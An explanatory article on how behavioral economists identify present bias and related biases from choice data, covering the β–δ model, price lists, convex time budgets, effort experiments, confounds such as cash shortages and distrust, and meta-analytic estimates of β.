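# How behavioral economists identify present bias and other biases from choice data

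## What it takes to recover a preference from choices

Behavioral economics studies how people's decisions depart from the standard model, in which a person has stable wants, holds reasonable beliefs and picks the best option available. Economists call a systematic departure a bias. A person with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now. A person with loss aversion minds a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and an inattentive buyer overlooks part of a price, such as a tax added at the till. To measure a bias, economists model a biased chooser and work out how strong the bias must be for the model to reproduce people's actual choices.

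A choice depends on a person's wants, beliefs, circumstances and mistakes, but the researcher sees only the choice. Two people can do the same thing for different reasons. To tell those reasons apart, a researcher needs data in which they lead to different choices, and has to rely on assumptions wherever such data are missing. AI researchers who try to infer human values from behavior have the same problem.

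### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a researcher offers someone $50 today or $55 in a month, and the person takes the $50. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, call this a "money earlier or later" decision. More than 60% of the 222 empirical papers on discounting that they collected used decisions of this kind. At least four things could explain the choice:

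- The person is impatient in a steady way, and values a dollar at less than 91 cents for each month of delay. At that rate a dollar in a year is worth less than 32 cents.
- The present has a special pull, and the person would be fairly patient about any two dates in the future.
- The person needs cash, perhaps because rent is due tomorrow and nobody will lend to them.
- The person doubts that the researcher will really pay in a month.

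The researcher then moves the same pair a year ahead, offering $50 in twelve months or $55 in thirteen. Economists call this shift a front-end delay. A steadily impatient person multiplies the value of a payment by the same factor δ for every month of waiting, so the earlier payment has a weight of δ¹² and the later one δ¹³. The ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is δ, as it was for today against next month, so this person must choose the same way both times. If someone who took $50 today prefers $55 in the year-ahead pair, steady impatience alone cannot explain both choices.

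The other explanations remain possible. When the payments are twelve and thirteen months away, neither is immediate, the need to pay tomorrow's rent doesn't affect the choice, and doubts about whether the payer will deliver are about the same for both. If the person instead takes the $50 both times, steady impatience is enough to explain both choices, and neither present bias nor a brief shortage of cash can by itself explain the year-ahead choice.

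In a 1738 passage that Cohen and colleagues quote, David Hume wrote that he always resolved to prefer the greater good when an action was a year away. As the time came closer, he felt a "new inclination to the present good" and found it hard to keep to his plan.

Separating the remaining explanations takes a different kind of variation. One way is to offer a reward other than money. McClure and colleagues offered thirsty participants squirts of juice, and roughly 40% took the earlier squirt when the choice was between now and five minutes from now. The share fell to 30% for ten minutes against fifteen, and to 20% for twenty against twenty-five. A shortage of cash cannot explain this pattern, although a thirst that participants expected to pass still could. Another way is to compare choices made when people have more or less cash. Carvalho, Meier and Wang found that low-income participants'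 present bias differed before and after payday in choices over money, but did not differ significantly in choices over effort. The need for cash is therefore a serious alternative explanation for apparent present bias in money experiments.

### Utility and noisy choice

Utility is a number that an economist attaches to an option so that preferred options get higher numbers. Nobody can observe it, so economists infer it from behavior. With the traditional method, revealed preference, they conclude that someone who takes an apple when they could have had a pear likes the apple at least as much. Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian turned this idea into sets of inequalities that a consumer's purchases must satisfy. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018) describes their work as an early example of combining theory with data to put bounds on behavior.

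Real people take the apple on Monday and the pear on Tuesday. To allow for this, economists use random utility models, which add to each option's utility a shock that the researcher does not see. The most common version, the logit model, assumes a particular bell-like distribution for the shocks (the type 1 extreme value distribution) and yields a simple formula for the probability of choosing A over B:

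P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two options, and b is choice precision, or how strongly choice frequencies respond to a difference in utility. At b = 0 the person chooses each option half the time. When b is large, the person almost always picks the option with higher utility. *Structural Behavioral Economics* (DellaVigna, 2018), a survey of how economists estimate models of biased choosers, writes the formula with the scale of the shocks, σ = 1/b, instead of b.

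If a person chooses A 73% of the time, the formula implies that b × (u_A − u_B) equals 1. That is true for a utility difference of 1 with a precision (b) of 1, a difference of 10 with a precision of 0.1, or a difference of 0.25 with a precision of 4. The choice rate alone therefore can't show whether the person has a strong preference but chooses erratically or has a weak preference and chooses precisely.

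Researchers often deal with this by setting b to 1 by convention and measuring utility in units of the shocks. Lewbel discusses the same convention for a wider class of models, in which doubling every coefficient and rescaling the function that turns them into predictions leaves everything observable unchanged. Fixing the scale is harmless if the quantity of interest doesn't depend on it, such as the predicted number of people who will choose A. It matters when comparing how strongly people prefer A. If a second person chooses A 88% of the time, the product is 2, but that person may have a preference twice as strong as the first person's or choose with twice the precision.

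Researchers can use money to separate b from the size of A's advantage. Suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time, and the researcher has to add $5 to B before the person picks each option half the time. Then A's advantage is worth $5, and b is 0.2 per dollar, because 0.2 × 5 = 1. The calculation assumes that each extra dollar adds the same utility and that the shocks stay the same size. DellaVigna calls this "pricing out" and finds some form of it in all the experiments that the survey singles out for simple estimation.

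### Identification, imprecision and misspecification

In economics, identification is the question of whether data of a given kind could ever determine the value of a parameter. Lewbel's definition starts from everything one could learn from an unlimited amount of such data. Two values of the parameter are observationally equivalent if both are compatible with that knowledge. The data identify the parameter if no two different values are observationally equivalent.

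Imprecision in the estimate is a separate problem that more data can fix. Suppose the 73% comes from 11 choices, 8 of them for A. The true frequency could then plausibly lie anywhere from 43% to 90%, which puts the product of precision and utility difference between about −0.3 and 2.2. With 1,100 choices and the same share, the range for the product shrinks to roughly 0.85 to 1.1. A million choices would shrink it almost to a point, but we still couldn't separate precision from utility difference.

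In practice the two problems can look alike. In 2010 DellaVigna and three coauthors ran a door-to-door experiment to measure how much people vote so that they can tell others they did. Some of the estimates were very noisy. The team then simulated data from a model with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters, a check DellaVigna now recommends before any data collection. The simulation showed that the design lacked a treatment. It measured what voters gained from saying they had voted, but not how they would feel about saying they had not, so a larger sample would not have helped. In 2011 the team repeated the experiment and told half of those who agreed to the survey that it would be eight minutes shorter if they said they had not voted.

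Misspecification is a mismatch between the model and the way people really choose. For example, the 73% chooser might always prefer A but look at the options only 46% of the time, and otherwise pick at random. This person would choose A 46% of the time by preference and another 27% by chance, which again makes 73%. A researcher who fits the logit model will report a product of 1 and find that it fits perfectly. The researcher will then conclude that the preference is mild or noisy, when in fact the person always prefers A but often fails to look. Someone deciding whether to help this person choose A would want to know which account is true, but can't learn that from the choice frequency alone.

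### Structural estimation

In lecture slides that accompany the survey, DellaVigna defines structural estimation as fitting a model to data to estimate key parameters and their confidence intervals. The researcher specifies what people want, what they believe and where the variation in their behavior comes from, then searches for the parameter values whose predictions come closest to the data.

Researchers mostly use two methods to estimate the parameters. In minimum distance estimation, they choose summary statistics, called moments, and find the parameters that bring the predicted moments closest to the observed ones, usually giving more weight to the more precisely measured moments. If the only moment is the 73% share, a product of 0.5 gives a prediction of 62%, which is 11 points too low, while a product of 1 matches the observed share. In maximum likelihood estimation, researchers find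 the parameters under which the full set of observations would have been most probable. For 73 choices of A out of 100, that probability is proportional to P(A)⁷³ × (1 − P(A))²⁷, which is largest when P(A) is 0.73. Both methods therefore give a product of 1, but neither can separate it into its factors.

Maximum likelihood uses all the information in the data, so its estimates are more precise if the model is right but less reliable if it is wrong. DellaVigna describes a typing task in which participants pressed keys about 1,800 times on average, while a handful pressed once or twice and quit. Under one common assumption about the cost of effort, the model uses the logarithm of effort, so the difference between 1 press and 3 counts as much as the difference between 1,000 and 3,000. Five or six quitters can then outweigh hundreds of ordinary participants. Minimum distance estimation on average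 effort avoids this problem, but it discards information and requires the researcher to choose which moments to match.

Every structural model also needs an account of why people in the same situation act differently. DellaVigna distinguishes three:

- Utility shocks, as in the logit model, make an option more or less attractive for reasons that the researcher does not see.
- Differing parameters mean that people really are different, for instance because some are more altruistic than others.
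- Implementation errors mean that people work out the best action and then miss it slightly, as when someone aims to complete 40 tasks and completes 43.

Assumptions about the noise in people's choices affect the preferences a model recovers. Apesteguia and Ballester showed that in a logit model with standard utility functions, the probability of choosing a risky option over a safe one first falls as risk aversion increases, then rises back towards 50% as the utility difference becomes small relative to the noise. Two quite different degrees of risk aversion can therefore match the same choice frequency. Models in which risk aversion varies from person to person do not have this problem.

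Often, most of the parameters in a structural model are of no interest in themselves. DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier wanted to know whether people give to door-to-door fundraisers because they like giving or because they dislike saying no. They left some households a flyer the day before the visit and recorded who opened the door and who gave. They fitted a model with 15 parameters to 70 moments. Six parameters described altruism and social pressure, meaning the dislike of refusing in person. The other nine were incidental, including the effort it takes a household to avoid being at home. If a flyer makes households 4 percentage points less likely to answer, that could mean a strong dislike of being asked or a very slight one, depending on how easy it is to stay away. So the team distributed other flyers, which announced surveys of 5 or 10 minutes for $0, $5 or $10, and used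 the responses to estimate the dollar value of the effort of avoidance. The surveys had nothing to do with charity, but they made the estimates of social pressure much more reliable.

### The case for and against structural work

DellaVigna stresses that one benefit of estimating a model is that it gives magnitudes. When an American firm changed its health plans, one plan became at least $1,000 a year worse than another for some employees, however much care they used. Of the employees in that plan, 80% stayed. Benjamin Handel fitted a model in which switching plans has a cost, and estimated that cost at $1,729, with a standard error of $28. Paperwork can't plausibly explain a cost that large, so the estimate counts as evidence of procrastination or inattention, even though the model contained no bias.

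An estimated model also makes predictions about situations outside the data used to estimate it. DellaVigna and three coauthors studied how unemployed Hungarians left unemployment as their benefits changed. In their preferred model, workers compare their income with what they have recently been used to and feel a shortfall as a loss. A rival model without this comparison fitted the data at least as well, but only by assuming that some workers' search effort responds to benefits with an elasticity of around 50, meaning that a 1% change in benefits shifts effort by about 50%. The team then applied both models, without further adjustment, to an earlier period and to workers with lower earnings. In the slides, the preferred model's squared prediction errors are 53 for the earlier period and 71 for the lower earners, compared with 111 and 224 for the rival. This is strong evidence against the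 rival model, and the original data could not have provided it.

Welfare analysis needs a model too. The team estimated from the charity experiment that refusing a well-liked local charity in person costs people about $4, and that the campaign left the average contacted household about $1 worse off, before counting the good that the donations did. In a model without social pressure, a visit could never make anyone worse off, because people could refuse without any loss. The $4 estimate depends on the assumption that social pressure explains a cluster of gifts of exactly $10. If people simply like round numbers, the estimate is too high.

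DellaVigna weighs this dependence on auxiliary assumptions against these benefits, along with the long hours and programming errors that come with complicated models. The clearest example comes from the same Hungarian study. When the team assumed that workers compare their income with its average over a number of past periods, they estimated that losses weigh 4.54 times as much as gains, with a standard error of 0.25. When they let the point of comparison adjust by a different rule, the model fitted about equally well, but the estimate rose to 16.9. The standard error did not reflect this uncertainty because it was calculated on the assumption that the first model was correct. Unemployed people are always on the losing side of the comparison, so it is hard to infer from their behavior how losses weigh against gains. DellaVigna still thinks the study shows that workers judge income against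 a reference point, but he has little confidence in the 4.54 estimate.

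## Measuring present bias with choices over money and work

Some people choose $50 today over $55 in a month, yet prefer the $55 when both payments are delayed by a year. Economists call this a preference reversal and usually describe it with the β–δ model, also known as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the formula in 1968, and it became widely used after David Laibson applied it to self-control in the 1990s.

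### The β–δ model

In the model, a person looking ahead from today values a stream of utilities as

U = u₀ + β × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility one period from now, and so on. The long-run discount factor δ applies once for each period of delay. The present-bias parameter β applies only once to all future utility, however long the delay. If β is 1, the person discounts at a steady rate. A β below 1 means present bias, and a β above 1 means the opposite, called future bias.

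If each dollar gives one unit of utility on the day it arrives, a person with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.99 per month values today's $50 at 50 and the $55 in a month at 0.8 × 0.99 × 55 = 43.6, so the person takes the $50. When the payments are twelve and thirteen months away, the $50 is worth 0.8 × 0.99¹² × 50 = 35.5 and the $55 is worth 0.8 × 0.99¹³ × 55 = 38.6. β reduces both values by the same proportion, and the person plans to wait for the $55. A year later, the values are again 50 and 43.6, and the person abandons the plan.

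These two choices only put a limit on β. With a δ of 0.99, every β below about 0.92 produces the reversal. A person with a β of 0.95 would wait both times, despite some present bias. To estimate β more precisely, researchers need to see how large the later payment must be before the person will wait.

Steady discounting explains impatience over short periods poorly. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, consider someone who cares 1% more about utility today than about utility tomorrow. At a steady daily rate, this person would weight utility a year from now at 0.99³⁶⁵, or 0.026. Nobody neglects next year that much, so even a little impatience from one day to the next points to present bias. But the argument is about utility, and researchers usually observe choices between payments.

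Psychologists often use a different formula, the hyperbola 1/(1 + kx), where x is the delay and k measures impatience. Under this formula, impatience declines gradually as the dates move further away, whereas in the β–δ model it drops all at once at the border between now and later, so it is important for experimenters to know where that border lies.

### Price lists and front-end delays

The traditional tool is the price list, in which a participant chooses repeatedly between a fixed sooner payment, such as $50 today, and a later payment that grows from row to row. If the participant refuses $58 in a month but switches to the later payment when it reaches $60, the amount they would value equally to $50 today lies between $58 and $60.

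Suppose the indifference point is $60. If utility is linear in money, then 50 = βδ × 60, so βδ is 0.833. This list alone cannot separate β from δ. A second list with a front-end delay offers $50 in twelve months against larger amounts in thirteen months. Both payments are in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels. If the indifference point on this list is $52, then δ is 50/52 = 0.962 and β is 0.833/0.962 = 0.87.

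Experimenters vary the interest rate within each list and the front-end delay across lists, so the sooner payment is immediate in some lists and delayed in others. Some experiments also vary the gap between the two payments, which shows how impatience grows with the length of the wait.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption of linear utility. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, point out that price lists commonly produce annual discount rates above 100%, much higher than estimates from saving and consumption data. Part of the reason may be that an extra dollar adds less utility when a person is already receiving many. If utility is the square root of the payment, $60 is only about 10% better than $50, so refusing to wait for $58 is weaker evidence of impatience. The same two indifference points then imply βδ = √(50/60) = 0.913 and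 δ = √(50/52) = 0.981, so β = 0.93. Assuming this curvature reduces the measured present bias from 13% to 7%.

Steffen Andersen and colleagues tried to solve this in 2008 by giving Danish participants a second set of lists, with choices between lotteries. They estimated the curvature of utility from the participants' caution about gambles, then used it to correct the discount rate, which fell from 25% to 10% a year. The correction works only if the curvature that makes people cautious about gambles also governs how they divide certain payments over time. When Andreoni and Sprenger measured both in the same students, they found no relationship between the two.

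Some experimenters delay every payment, including the sooner one, so that distrust of the payer and the trouble of collecting the money affect both dates equally. O'Donoghue and Rabin object that if present bias concerns only what happens now, the delay also removes the bias. In that case, the experiment can measure δ but not β.

### Convex time budgets

Andreoni and Sprenger replaced the either-or choice with a budget that participants could divide. In January 2009, 97 students at the University of California, San Diego each divided 45 such budgets. In one, a student had 100 tokens, each worth 16 cents on the sooner date or 20 cents on the later one. The student could take $16 sooner, $20 later, or a mixture, such as $8 sooner and $10 later. The method is called a convex time budget because participants can choose mixtures along the line between the two extreme options.

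Across the 45 budgets, the sooner date was the same day, 7 days away or 35 days away, and the later date came 35, 70 or 98 days after that. The researchers also varied the value of the sooner tokens, so that the gain from waiting ranged from zero to 100 percent.

To see how these variations separate the parameters, suppose that a payment c gives utility proportional to c^α, where α = 1 means linear utility and a smaller α means more curvature. Giving up one sooner dollar brings 1 + r later dollars. At the best division, the last dollar moved costs exactly as much utility as it brings:

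c_sooner^(α−1) = β^N × δ^k × (1 + r) × c_later^(α−1)

N is 1 if the sooner payment comes today and 0 otherwise, and k is the number of days between payments. Taking logarithms gives

log(c_sooner / c_later) = [N × log β + k × log δ + log(1 + r)] / (α − 1)

Researchers can identify each parameter in the equation from a different change in people's choices. They identify α from the response to the interest rate, because someone with nearly linear utility moves almost everything to the better-paying date, while someone with curved utility keeps a more even split. Once they know α, they can identify δ from the response to a longer gap between the dates. They identify β from how the division changes when the sooner date becomes today.

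For example, suppose that α is 0.5 and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. At an interest rate of 25%, the person allots 64 cents to the sooner date for every dollar allotted to the later date if both dates lie in the future. When the sooner date is today, the amount rises to 79 cents. The logarithm of the ratio of the sooner amount to the later one rises by 0.21, and multiplying by α − 1 gives log β = −0.105, so β is 0.90. If α were 0.9, the same rise would imply a β of 0.98. The estimate of present bias still depends on curvature, but the researcher can now estimate both from the same choices.

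Andreoni and Sprenger took several steps to make the payment dates equally convenient. They delivered personal checks to campus mailboxes, even for payments due on the day of the experiment. Every student received two checks whatever they chose, because the researchers split a $10 participation fee between the dates. The students addressed their own envelopes and got Andreoni's business card, with an invitation to call if a payment went missing. In a survey, 97% said they trusted that the money would come.

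In the main estimates, the annual discount rate was 30%, α was 0.92, and β was 1.004 with a standard error of 0.002, so the students showed no present bias. Andreoni and Sprenger suggested that earlier experiments had partly measured distrust and inconvenience. They also acknowledged that a check arriving hours later might not count as "now", and that money might be the wrong reward for detecting present bias.

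A weakness of convex budgets is that many answers lie at a corner, with every token on one date. About 70% of the students' answers did, and 36 of the 97 students never divided a budget. A corner shows that the student wanted at least that extreme an allocation, but not how much further they would have gone. Researchers usually handle this with Tobit regression, which treats a corner as a limit on what they can observe. Despite this weakness, Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2013) found in *On Measuring Time Preferences* that estimates from convex budgets predicted new choices better than estimates from paired price lists for time and risk. Cheung (2024) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Time preference* that there is still no agreed best method.

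### Why payment dates can mislead

The β–δ formula discounts utility, and a payment usually isn't utility. Someone can receive $50 today and spend it in March, or enjoy a dinner tonight and pay for it with money that arrives next month. O'Donoghue and Rabin consider this the most basic lesson about discounting models, and one that newcomers sometimes forget.

If a person wants to spend $50 tonight and can borrow at 2% a month, they should still choose $55 in a month over $50 today. They can borrow $50 for tonight, repay $51 when the payment arrives and keep the remaining $4, however impatient they are. If they also earn 0.5% a month on savings, they should take the sooner payment whenever waiting earns less than 0.5% and the later one whenever it earns more than 2%. Their choices on a price list would therefore reveal little besides the rates at which they can borrow and save.

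Choices over money can therefore hide present bias in people with savings or credit. They can also make people who are short of cash look present-biased, as with the tenant who needs rent money tomorrow. Present bias can even lead people to receive money later. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of someone who keeps putting off the tedious work of arranging their retirement savings, and so delays the returns.

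In practice, many people don't use the experimenter's offers as a bank would. O'Donoghue and Rabin say it is an open question what these people are doing instead. They may see a payment in the laboratory as a treat to enjoy that day, in which case researchers can learn something about utility from their choices. But the researcher has to assume this, and it may be true of only some participants.

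### From a postponed task to an estimate of β

Choices over work avoid much of the problem with choices over money, because effort is unpleasant when a person exerts it, and people cannot borrow finished work as they can borrow money. In a typical experiment, a participant divides a fixed amount of dull work between two dates, once before either date and again on the earlier one.

Let x be the share that the person does now and 1 − x the share left for later. Suppose that doing an amount e costs e^γ in discomfort. If γ is above 1, each additional task is harder to bear than the one before, which gives people a reason to spread the work out. Over a delay of a week or so δ is close to 1, so the person chooses x to minimize

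x^γ + β × (1 − x)^γ

At the best split, moving a little more work to today adds as much discomfort now as it saves later, after β has discounted the saving:

γ × x^(γ−1) = β × γ × (1 − x)^(γ−1)

The γ in front cancels. Dividing by (1 − x)^(γ−1), taking logarithms and allowing for the unexplained part of people's choices gives the estimating equation:

(γ − 1) × log(x / (1 − x)) = log β + noise

When the person plans in advance, both dates lie in the future, so β applies to both costs and cancels, and the best plan is to split the work 50/50. If the person makes that plan but does only 45% of the work when the first date arrives, log(x / (1 − x)) is log(45/55), or −0.20. If γ is 2, log β is also −0.20 and β is about 0.82. If γ is 3, log β is −0.40 and β is about 0.67.

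The two estimates differ because γ determines how steeply discomfort rises with work. The more steeply it rises, the more discomfort a person adds by leaving 55% for later, and the stronger the present bias needed to explain that choice. Researchers who observe only the 45% choice cannot distinguish strong present bias with steeply rising discomfort from slight present bias with gently rising discomfort, however many times the person repeats the choice.

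Researchers separate β from γ by changing the exchange rate between the dates. Suppose that each task done on the earlier date now removes 1.5 tasks from the later one. A person planning in advance with a γ of 2 will do 1.5 times as many tasks on the earlier date as on the later one. With a γ of 3, an uneven load is more unpleasant, and the ratio is only √1.5, or about 1.22. Researchers can therefore infer γ from the response to the exchange rate, then use it to calculate β from the broken plan.

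### Money and work in the same people

In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) ran this kind of experiment over seven weeks at the University of California, Berkeley. One job was to transcribe rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters, and the other was to complete rows in Tetris. A task in either job took just under a minute. In the first week, participants allocated up to 50 tasks of each job between weeks 2 and 3, at five exchange rates. In week 2 they made the same decisions again. A random draw then picked one of these decisions for them to carry out, with a 90% chance that it came from week 2.

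The design avoids several complications that come with money. Everyone who finished received the same $100 in week 7, so the choices affected when people worked but not what they earned. Participants also had to do ten tasks of each job every week, whatever they had chosen, so they couldn't avoid logging in by postponing work.

In the first week, the 80 participants in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date. When the date came, they cut this to 24.1. The estimated β was 0.89 (standard error 0.03), and it was similar for the two jobs, at 0.90 for the Greek letters and 0.88 for Tetris. The estimated γ was 1.59. With this γ, the simple equation above also gives a β of 0.89 for the person who moved from 50% to 45%. Augenblick and colleagues, however, added the compulsory tasks to the work on each date. Adding ten tasks to each side of a 50-task budget in the example,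 with the same γ, raises β to 0.92, so the way a researcher treats compulsory work noticeably affects the estimate.

The same people also made convex-budget choices over money. When the sooner date was the present, they received the sooner payment immediately, in cash, in the laboratory. Their β for money was 0.97, or 0.99 when the analysis included only payments three weeks apart. Both figures differ significantly from the estimate for work. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) later found the same contrast in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*. They also asked participants to predict their own choices, as Augenblick and Matthew Rabin had done.

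People's present bias for money was almost uncorrelated with their present bias for work (−0.05). This may be partly because each individual estimate is based on few choices and is therefore noisy. When people were simply classified as present-biased or not, using additional data from the second half of the experiment, the correlation between the money and work classifications was 0.24.

Augenblick and colleagues then tested whether participants themselves saw their changes of plan as a problem. In week 4 they offered to make the advance plan count with a probability of 90% rather than 10%. When this was free, 59% accepted. In week 2 these people had cut their earlier workload by 3.6 tasks on average, against 0.9 for the others. Someone who changes their mind at random would have no reason to commit to the advance plan. But demand for the arrangement was weak, since hardly anyone would pay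 even 25 cents for it.

Work is still not a perfect measure of utility. A participant who transcribes fewer letters today may do the laundry instead, leaving the day's total discomfort unchanged. People who sign up to wait seven weeks for $100 may also be more patient than most. Participants can change their plans for reasons other than present bias, such as a taste shock from an unexpectedly busy day or the complexity of the decision.

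### How soon money must arrive

If present bias applies only to immediate rewards, people may treat a check that reaches their mailbox by the end of the afternoon as a later payment. Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2017), in *How Soon Is Now?*, tested this with 494 adults in Nairobi, using Kenya's mobile-money system M-Pesa. Each participant divided 48 budgets between a sooner and a later date. The sooner date was the same day, two weeks away or four weeks away, and the later date was two or four weeks after that. The typical participant earned more than four times as much in the experiment as people in the sample normally spent in a day.

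In one treatment, every payment arrived at the time of day when the session ended, so a same-day payment reached the participant's phone as they left. In the other, every payment arrived at the close of the business day. The researchers made all payments through M-Pesa, which kept trust and convenience about equal across dates. Participants could turn the money into cash at a shop across the street.

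With immediate payment, the estimates of β ranged from 0.902 to 0.924. When same-day payments came at the end of the day, people discounted future payments by less than 1% relative to them, so a wait of a few hours removed nearly all of the present bias. This supports the β–δ model's assumption that the value people place on a payment drops sharply right after the present. It also plausibly explains why Andreoni and Sprenger found no present bias when they delivered checks to mailboxes.

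Balakrishnan and colleagues also checked whether a need for cash could explain the result. Participants with less access to savings or credit did not have significantly different time preferences, and people did not shift payments to days when they expected to be short of money. Participants also did not simply compare the experiment's returns with outside interest rates. Most of those with substantial savings sometimes split a budget between earlier and later payments even when waiting four weeks would have more than doubled their money, a return no lender or savings account could match.

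It is less clear why Augenblick and colleagues found so little present bias for money, since they too paid cash on the spot. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that the choices in the two experiments differed less than the estimates did. In both, participants moved between 2% and 3% of the budget towards the sooner date when that date was the present. Much of the difference in the estimates probably comes from how these shifts are converted into β. The Berkeley students put everything on one date in 86% of their money choices, which implies almost linear utility, while the Kenyan participants split the money between dates 60% of the time, which implies more curvature. When utility is more curved, a shift of the same size implies a β further below 1.

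### Averages across many studies

Experiments differ so much in rewards, participants and methods that researchers have turned to meta-analysis, which combines estimates from many studies. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) gathered 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. About 77% of the estimates were below 1.

Their averages depend on how they weight the studies. In the simplest method, an estimate counts in proportion to its precision, so one with a standard error of 0.002 counts a hundred times as much as one with a standard error of 0.02. A few very precise estimates near 1 dominate, and the average is 0.994 for money and 0.907 for effort. A second method allows the true β to vary from study to study, so that no single experiment can dominate. It gives 0.976 for money, which is not significantly different from 1, and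 0.880 for effort.

Both averages could be too low if researchers selectively report results that show present bias. Suppose the true β is 1. Estimates will scatter around it, more widely in less precise studies. If the imprecise estimates above 1 go unreported, the remaining imprecise estimates will average well below 1. Imai and colleagues therefore fitted a line relating the estimates to their standard errors, and used it to predict the β for a study with a standard error of zero.

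For effort, this line predicts a β of 0.89 for a study with a standard error of 0.05 but 0.99 for a perfectly precise one, so this correction removes the evidence for present bias. Two other corrections still show present bias, with a β of 0.90 and 0.93. Imai and colleagues note that no correction method works best in all circumstances, but their summary gives 0.90 to 0.93 as the corrected range for effort. The disagreement is hard to resolve with only 24 effort estimates from 9 studies. A link between low estimates and large standard errors could also have a cause other than selective reporting, since the noisier experiments may have used tasks or participants with stronger present bias. For money, all three corrections give a β between 0.99 and 1.

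Among the money experiments, estimates of β were lower when participants received the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than when they received it later the same day, in line with the Kenyan result.

*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) covered a wider range of studies, including those that used price lists and other methods besides convex budgets, and those with rewards such as food and health outcomes. Its sample had 62 papers, and the average β for money was 0.82, or 0.87 after correction for selective reporting. The same team's update, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2025), included 86 studies and raised the corrected figure for money to 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97). For all other rewards together, β was 0.75 (interval 0.64 to 0.86), with no evidence of selective reporting. Present bias for effort was stronger than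 for money but weaker than for rewards that people consume.

| Meta-analysis | Reward | Selective reporting | Average β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | Not corrected | 0.98–0.99 |
| Imai and colleagues | Money | Corrected, three methods | 0.99–1.00 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | Not corrected | 0.88–0.91 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | Corrected, three methods | 0.90–0.99 |
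| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | Money | Corrected | 0.94 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | Effort, food and other non-monetary rewards | No evidence of it | 0.75 |

The two teams agree that present bias is weaker for money than for other rewards, but they disagree about whether it exists for money at all. Differences between their samples explain some of this disagreement. In the 2021 data, half of the estimates came from price lists, and convex budgets tended to give values closer to 1. That difference was no longer significant once Cheung and colleagues accounted for other features of the studies, so the measurement method may not be the main cause. They also found stronger present bias among adults in general than among university students, who supply much of the evidence from convex budgets.

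An experiment with Chinese teenagers by Cheung, Tymula and Wang also counts against the view that people show no present bias over money. Participants allotted 4.2% more food and 7% more money to the sooner date when they decided on that day than when they decided in advance. Their time preferences for money also predicted body weight, drinking, smoking and school performance better than their time preferences for food did. Researchers can thus learn about self-control in daily life from choices over payments, even though the theory gives little reason to expect this.

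## What else can produce the pattern of present bias

A β below 1 describes choices that are less patient when the sooner option is immediate than when both options lie in the future. People can choose this way without giving the present any special weight. They may be short of cash, doubt that a promised payment will arrive, misjudge the effect of a long delay, or learn something new between making a plan and carrying it out. Researchers can design an experiment to exclude any one of these explanations, but it often leaves another possible.

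### Shortages of cash

People who can borrow and save have reason to compare an experimenter's offers with outside interest rates. *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences* (Dean and Sautmann, 2021) shows that those rates can shape choices even if nobody borrows against the experimental payments, as long as people have already arranged their ordinary spending sensibly.

In a simple example, two people each earn 3 now and 3 later, and can borrow and save at zero interest. Their utility in each period is the logarithm of spending, so a small extra payment adds utility at a rate of 1/c for someone who spends c. The patient person has a δ of 1 and spends 3 in each period. The impatient person has a δ of 1/2, so they borrow 1 and spend 4 now and 2 later. An extra payment adds utility at a rate of 1/3 in either period for the patient person. For the impatient person, the rate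 is 1/4 now and 1/2 later, which δ reduces to 1/4. Each person therefore values a small payment equally on the two dates, and chooses the later payment whenever it is larger. They make the same choices on a price list because the impatient person has already borrowed to spend more now.

Poor households rarely have access to a single fixed interest rate. Borrowing usually becomes more expensive as their savings run down, so the value of cash today depends on their recent income and expenses. A household facing a sudden repair bill can look present-biased on a price list, and one that has just had an unusually good week can look future-biased.

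To test this account, Dean and Sautmann followed 1,013 households in Mali for three weeks. They offered choices between money on one date and money a week later, and recorded income, savings, spending and adverse events. Households were more patient after an unexpected gain in income and when they had more savings, and less patient after an adverse event. People would not have responded this way if they had considered the experiment in isolation from the rest of their lives, or if they could borrow and save freely at a fixed rate. The link with savings is also evidence against the opposite extreme, in which households can neither borrow nor save.

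Averaging over many households does not solve the problem. In Dean and Sautmann's model, average choices reveal people's time preferences only if people can neither borrow nor save, and the Malian data contradict that condition. The evidence from other places is mixed. Of the earlier studies Dean and Sautmann cite, five found a relationship between measured time preferences and people's finances, and three did not. The Kenyan experiment with mobile money also found no significant relationship between measured time preferences and access to savings or credit. Researchers can record participants' finances alongside their choices, or avoid most of the problem by having participants make choices about effort instead of money.

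### Distrust and the pull of certainty

Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that the experimenter will never send any of the delayed payments. A payment handed over today counts in full, and every later payment counts for 90% of its value, however long the delay. A β of 0.9 discounts later payments in the same way, so no set of price lists completed on a single day can distinguish this person from someone who has that β and trusts the experimenter.

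Researchers can separate distrust of the experimenter from present bias by returning to the same people later, if trust has grown in the meantime. Suppose a distrustful person and a present-biased person both plan to wait from week 4 to week 5 for a larger payment. By week 4 the experimenter has come back and paid other participants, so the distrustful person no longer worries about being paid. That person keeps to the plan, while the present-biased person abandons it.

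Even people who trust the payer may value certainty for its own sake. In a 1995 experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, described in Reddinger's *Temptation* (2025), people made hypothetical choices between $50 and $55 four weeks later. When the $50 was immediate, 82% chose it. When the payments were 26 and 30 weeks away, only 37% did. When every payment had only a 50% chance of arriving, 39% chose the immediate $50 and 33% chose the $50 in 26 weeks. In the β–δ model, halving the expected value of both options should not change people's choices. In the experiment, it removed most of the extra appeal of the immediate payment, so part of that appeal probably came from certainty.

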